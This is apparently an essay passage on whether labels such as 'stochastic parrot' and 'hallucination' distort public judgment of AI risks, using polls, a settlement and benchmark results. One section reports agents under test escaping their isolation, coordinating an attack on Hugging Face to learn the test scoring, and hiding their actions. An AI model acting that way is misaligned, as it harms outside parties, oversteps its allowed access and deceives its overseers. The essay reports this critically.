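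They still hold researchers and companies responsible, on the grounds that anyone could foresee the misunderstanding. They don't consider a footnote or quotation marks a sufficient excuse. The complaint has a long history in AI research. In the 1970s Drew McDermott criticized programmers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something.

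Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. They settled in September 2024, with no fine, and Pieces denied doing anything wrong.

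Part of the argument fits this case well. A busy doctor could easily read the claim as meaning that the summaries are almost never wrong. But "severe" excludes some errors, and "hallucination" may exclude others, such as leaving out an allergy. If a hospital complained about an omission, the company could answer that it had never counted omissions. The precision of the figure also makes it sound well tested. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a check of 300,000 summaries would still find no severe hallucinations about 5 percent of the time:

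(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

So a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95 percent confident that the rate was lower than that.

The part about human-like meanings fits this case less well, because nobody alleged that hospitals had bought the software thinking it perceived things. The phrase "severe error rate" would also have left buyers unsure which errors counted and who had looked for them, and the state could have challenged it under the same consumer protection law. The word "hallucination" helped define the claim in dispute, but it probably didn't change the outcome.

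The case also suggests that using an ambiguous word does not protect a company from the law. Consumer protection law is about whether a claim misleads its audience, so a private technical definition is a poor defense. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a rate, it must either disclose what the rate means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor check it. Pieces can still use the word "hallucination", but hospitals can now find out whether the term covers omissions such as a missing allergy.

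## Do the labels lead people to misjudge AI's risks?

Even if the labels have changed few laws, they could affect which dangers people notice. The table gives one reading of what a person would infer from each label without knowing the arguments behind it.

| Label | Harm it points to | Harm it leaves out | Whom it makes responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stochastic parrot" | People rely on fluent text with no understanding behind it | Damage by a system that is good at a hard task | Nobody in particular, though the 2021 paper criticized developers |
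| "Hallucination" | False statements that look like facts | True statements that mislead, and harmful actions | The model |
| "Bullshit" | Confident answers from a source indifferent to truth | Harm from a system that is careful to be right | The model, or the company that sells it |
| "Slop" | Poor content that crowds out better work | Harm from skillful work, such as a convincing fake | The people who publish it and the platforms that spread it |

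Some familiar harms don't appear in the second column. For example, an employer's software might rank older job applicants lower without producing false statements or publishing anything, so none of the four labels would describe the problem.

### Which label fits an agent that does something unwanted?

All four labels, in the senses people now argue about, were made for systems that produce content, and none describes an agent that takes actions nobody wanted.

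In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The investigation was independent of OpenAI, and two of the three investigators work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

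"Hallucination" covers false output, and the agents did make a false assumption about the scoring, but the attack would have been no more acceptable if they had been right. "Slop" doesn't apply, since the complaint isn't about poor content. "Bullshit" seems closer, because some agents also looked for ways to disguise what they had done. But hiding the truth requires paying attention to it, so in Frankfurt's terms this is more like lying. Someone could stretch "stochastic parrot" to fit by arguing that the agents were reproducing patterns from text about hackers, but even if that were true, the attack would have been no less harmful to Hugging Face.

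This kind of failure has no established name, so journalists describe it in words normally used for people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) has headings such as "They built an organization" and "They sacrificed their own". Wijk and colleagues describe the supposed sacrifice more plainly, as agents joining experiments that put their own tasks at risk but produced information for the group. The Axios version is easier to remember, but it adds the suggestion that the agents were loyal.

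"Unauthorized action" would be a duller name that fits the incident. Lin recommends that anyone describing what a model can do also specify the tools and software around it. For an agent, that would include any ability to run commands on a network.

### Do deflationary labels make people complacent?

Critics worry that deflationary labels, which present a system as less than it seems, will make people underestimate the danger. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, from January 2026, criticizes "stochastic parrot" on these grounds. It accepts that the phrase suited early language models, but argues that people who know little about AI may now take it to mean that the systems can't do much. This might make them more vulnerable to the risks of using the systems. The phrase might also "dampen the demand for regulation".

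The paper's underlying objection is that the phrase conflates whether an LLM's speech differs in kind from a person's with whether it is worse. A calculator, for example, works very differently from a mathematician but is better at long division.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" would reduce demand for regulation only if people concluded from it that AI is weak, that weak AI is fairly safe, and that safe AI needs fewer rules. The first conclusion is natural but wrong about the leading systems of 2026, and no one has tested whether people draw it from the phrase.

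A system's weakness can itself make it dangerous, for example if a hospital relies on it to read scans. Someone who thinks of chatbots as parrots therefore has a good reason to want limits on where companies use them, and Bender and her co-authors did ask for more regulation in 2023. So the label may affect which rules people want more than whether they want any. It gives them a reason to support restrictions on AI in medicine, but less reason to support safety tests for agents that are good at hacking.

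There is little sign that the American public has lost interest in rules for AI. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91 percent of adults in September thought it important for the country to set guardrails, and only 7 percent thought it unimportant. Even if the word "parrot" had persuaded all of that 7 percent, it would have lowered support by only 7 points. "Guardrails" in general are easy to agree with, but 86 percent also supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

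The polls do show a kind of complacency, since few voters treat AI as a priority. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Of the voters surveyed, 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two.

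That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did make AI a top issue:

- Among voters who thought extinction likely, 2/27, or about 7 percent, made AI a top issue.
- Among all other voters, 4/73, or about 5 percent, did.

Voters who expected the worst from AI were hardly more likely to treat it as a priority, and the published figures are rounded, so there may be no real difference between the two groups. These voters aren't underestimating what AI can do, so a more impressive name for it would probably not change how they rank it. They may think the government can't help, or that rent and medical bills are more urgent.

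The charge that these labels mislead people is harder to dismiss for the small number who write the rules. A legislator who thinks AI agents are harmless because they "only predict words" could block a bill that most voters want. But finding such cases would require records of why legislators voted as they did, and there is little evidence so far that "stochastic parrot" affected any law.

### Does talk of powerful AI distract from present harms?

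Some defenders of deflationary labels make the opposite charge. They think talk of superhuman machines distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. Bender and Alex Hanna made this argument in a 2023 *Scientific American* article. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from the same year that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, a label that makes AI sound less impressive might help by turning attention back to present harms.

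*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. In one version, warnings of extinction increase hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. According to the paper, a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings, and it is unclear why more investment would have to mean less attention to present harms. Another version concerns the prominence of technology executives in the debate. The paper partly accepts this version, because executives who resist regulation and argue for self-regulation could certainly distract from current harms. But it also notes that companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

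Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public attention directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024, the first and third in the United States and the second split between the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in writing style.

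Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
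| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If people had a fixed amount of concern to divide between present and future, the entries in the last three rows should be negative. The only negative entry is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not appear in Study 3, which was larger. Of the results for immediate harm, only the increase in Study 1 passed that threshold. The warnings made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, although the result was less certain when participants in Study 3 answered the same question on a ten-point scale.

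People in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as more within AI's abilities. Most participants therefore didn't seem to need a label to remind them of AI's immediate harms.

These are good experiments on what individuals think just after reading the news, but the distraction charge is partly about institutions. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, whereas newspapers have limited space and committees have limited hearing time, so covering one subject can leave less room for the other. Freire and colleagues say the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. They also cite Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

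Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings, not labels, so a deflationary label might still draw attention to present harms, but only to those it brings to mind. "Slop" could help a journalist interest an editor in a story about fake travel guides. "Stochastic parrot" wouldn't help much with a story about biased hiring software, even though the 2021 paper discussed bias at length. Naming the harm, as in "hiring software that marks down older applicants", would probably draw more attention to it than any of the four labels.

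### Mockery and fear in the 2026 polls

Americans in 2026 have a low opinion of AI's output, but they are not relaxed about its dangers, as we might expect them to be if mocking AI made people feel safe. In a March Gartner survey of 307 US consumers, 49 percent thought generative AI had made content worse (Davison, 2026, *Consumers say GenAI has made content quality worse*). In a CNET survey of social media users, only 11 percent found AI-generated content useful or entertaining, and 21 percent wanted it banned from social media (EMARKETER, *Consumers doubt AI content, raising brand trust stakes*). Most Americans also take a negative view of businesses' use of AI in advertising (Ray, 2026, *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*).

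In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

Different people answered these surveys, but if Gartner's 49 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent both held for all adults, the two groups would have to overlap:

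49 + 73 − 100 = 22

At least 22 percent would think that AI had made content worse and also worry that it could threaten humanity. These views are consistent, because the first is about what people publish with AI today and the second is about what future systems might do. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent said they were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous agents.

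How much fear a survey finds depends heavily on the question. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that survey results on AI vary with wording, sampling and timing. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something that could potentially happen, and 73 percent said they were. In Jain's survey, 27 percent said extinction was likely. The two results may be compatible, because people can reasonably worry about something they consider unlikely, such as a house fire. Recent warnings about rogue agents, which Quinnipiac's release mentions, may also have raised its figure.

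These polls can't show whether the labels made people more or less afraid. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

The jump in concern came when "hallucination" and "stochastic parrot" were spreading, but also when millions of people first used a chatbot and leading AI scientists publicly warned of extinction. The trend alone can't show which of these caused it. "Slop" became popular between 2024 and 2025, and concern barely changed. The word may have had no effect, or it may have kept concern from rising.

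An overall figure can also hide differences between groups. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 percent and 44 percent. If a label caused the rise among liberals, we would need to explain why it had almost no effect on conservatives. They may have heard it less often or from people they trusted less. Politics could also account for the whole difference.

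### How much distrust is the right amount?

In March 2026, 76 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI "hardly ever" or "only some of the time", according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Whether that is too little trust depends on how reliable AI is, because a well-calibrated user trusts a system about as much as its record justifies.

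*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best figures on how reliably AI models answer easy questions. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and come in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models tested got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. But when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all, the same five succeeded on an average of only 86 percent of the groups.

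Suppose a chatbot is right 97 percent of the time. Ann trusts every answer and Bob trusts none. In 100 answers, Ann accepts 3 false ones and Bob rejects 97 true ones. If every mistake matters equally, Bob does about 32 times worse, though he may feel he is being careful.

Mistakes don't all matter equally, however. If Bob checks each answer instead of ignoring it, and a check takes one minute and always works, he spends 100 minutes and accepts nothing false. Ann spends no time checking but pays for three errors. Bob's approach is better if

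3 × cost of an error > 100 minutes

which means that an average error has to cost more than about 33 minutes. So Ann's approach makes sense for the release dates of films and Bob's for doses of medicine, even though the chatbot is equally accurate on both in this example.

Now suppose a job needs 16 correct answers like those in the test. Ann expects it to succeed every time, but it succeeds 86 percent of the time, so her error grows from 3 percentage points to 14. Bob expects it never to succeed, so his error is still much larger, at 86 points.

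The 86 percent may look surprisingly low next to 97, but it is higher than it would be if errors fell at random. In that case the chance of 16 correct answers would be

0.97^16 ≈ 0.61

The models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, so asking again would not have exposed those errors. Anyone who quotes the 86 percent also needs to explain it, because readers could easily take it to mean that 14 in every 100 answers are wrong.

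### When does a warning word help?

Suppose hearing "hallucination" lowers everyone's trust by 10 points, except Bob's, which is already zero and can't fall. The table adds Cara, who expects the chatbot to succeed 60 percent of the time, and shows how far each person's expectation is from the truth.

| Task | True success rate | Ann's error before and after | Cara's error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
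| One answer | 97% | 3 → 7 | 37 → 47 |
| 16 correct answers | 86% | 14 → 4 | 26 → 36 |

For single answers, the warning makes both of them less accurate, even Ann, who trusted the chatbot completely, because the word lowers her trust too far. For the longer job, it makes Ann 10 points more accurate and Cara 10 points less accurate. In a population of people like these two, the warning would reduce the total error on the longer job only if Anns outnumbered Caras.

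In general, if someone's trust *b* is above the true rate *f*, a warning that lowers it by *s* points helps when

*s* < 2(*b* − *f*)

For Ann, the limit is 6 points on single answers and 28 on the longer job.

The Quinnipiac result suggests there are many people like Cara, but it doesn't prove that most Americans trust AI too little. The question covered AI in general, and people may have been thinking of harder tasks or weaker systems. The weakest model Kelly and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 68.7 percent right on a single try and met the 16-answer standard for only 18.6 percent of the groups. Its users might need a warning that would mislead users of the best model.

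The figures also come only from questions that at least one model had failed during development, so a leading chatbot would probably do better on simple questions picked at random. It might do much worse on obscure ones, such as the birthday of a little-known researcher. For comparison, people answering one question from each group without tools got 90.8 percent right.

Users can't learn from a general warning where to be careful, and their own sense of what is difficult may mislead them. In the material Kelly and colleagues collected while building the test, people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, while the models did the reverse. Someone who assumes that a chatbot is good at the same things she is will trust it most where it is weakest. Many of its errors are also small, such as a count that is off by one, so they won't look suspicious.

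About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors in perceiving images, most often about positions or the number of objects. A user who has learned the word "hallucination" from stories about lawyers won't think to check a chatbot's count of mugs. Only about 8 percent of the wrong answers were the kind of error that "stochastic parrot" would lead someone to expect, in which the model gave the answer to a familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed. A notice such as "check anything the chatbot counts or locates in a picture" would lower trust where most of these errors occur without lowering it elsewhere.

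Kelly and colleagues tested single questions without tools, so their results can't be used to judge how far to trust an agent to stay within its instructions. That judgment requires a separate measure, such as how often an agent does something its user didn't authorize. A company could know exactly how accurate its agents are and still be unprepared for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which greater skill made the agents more dangerous.
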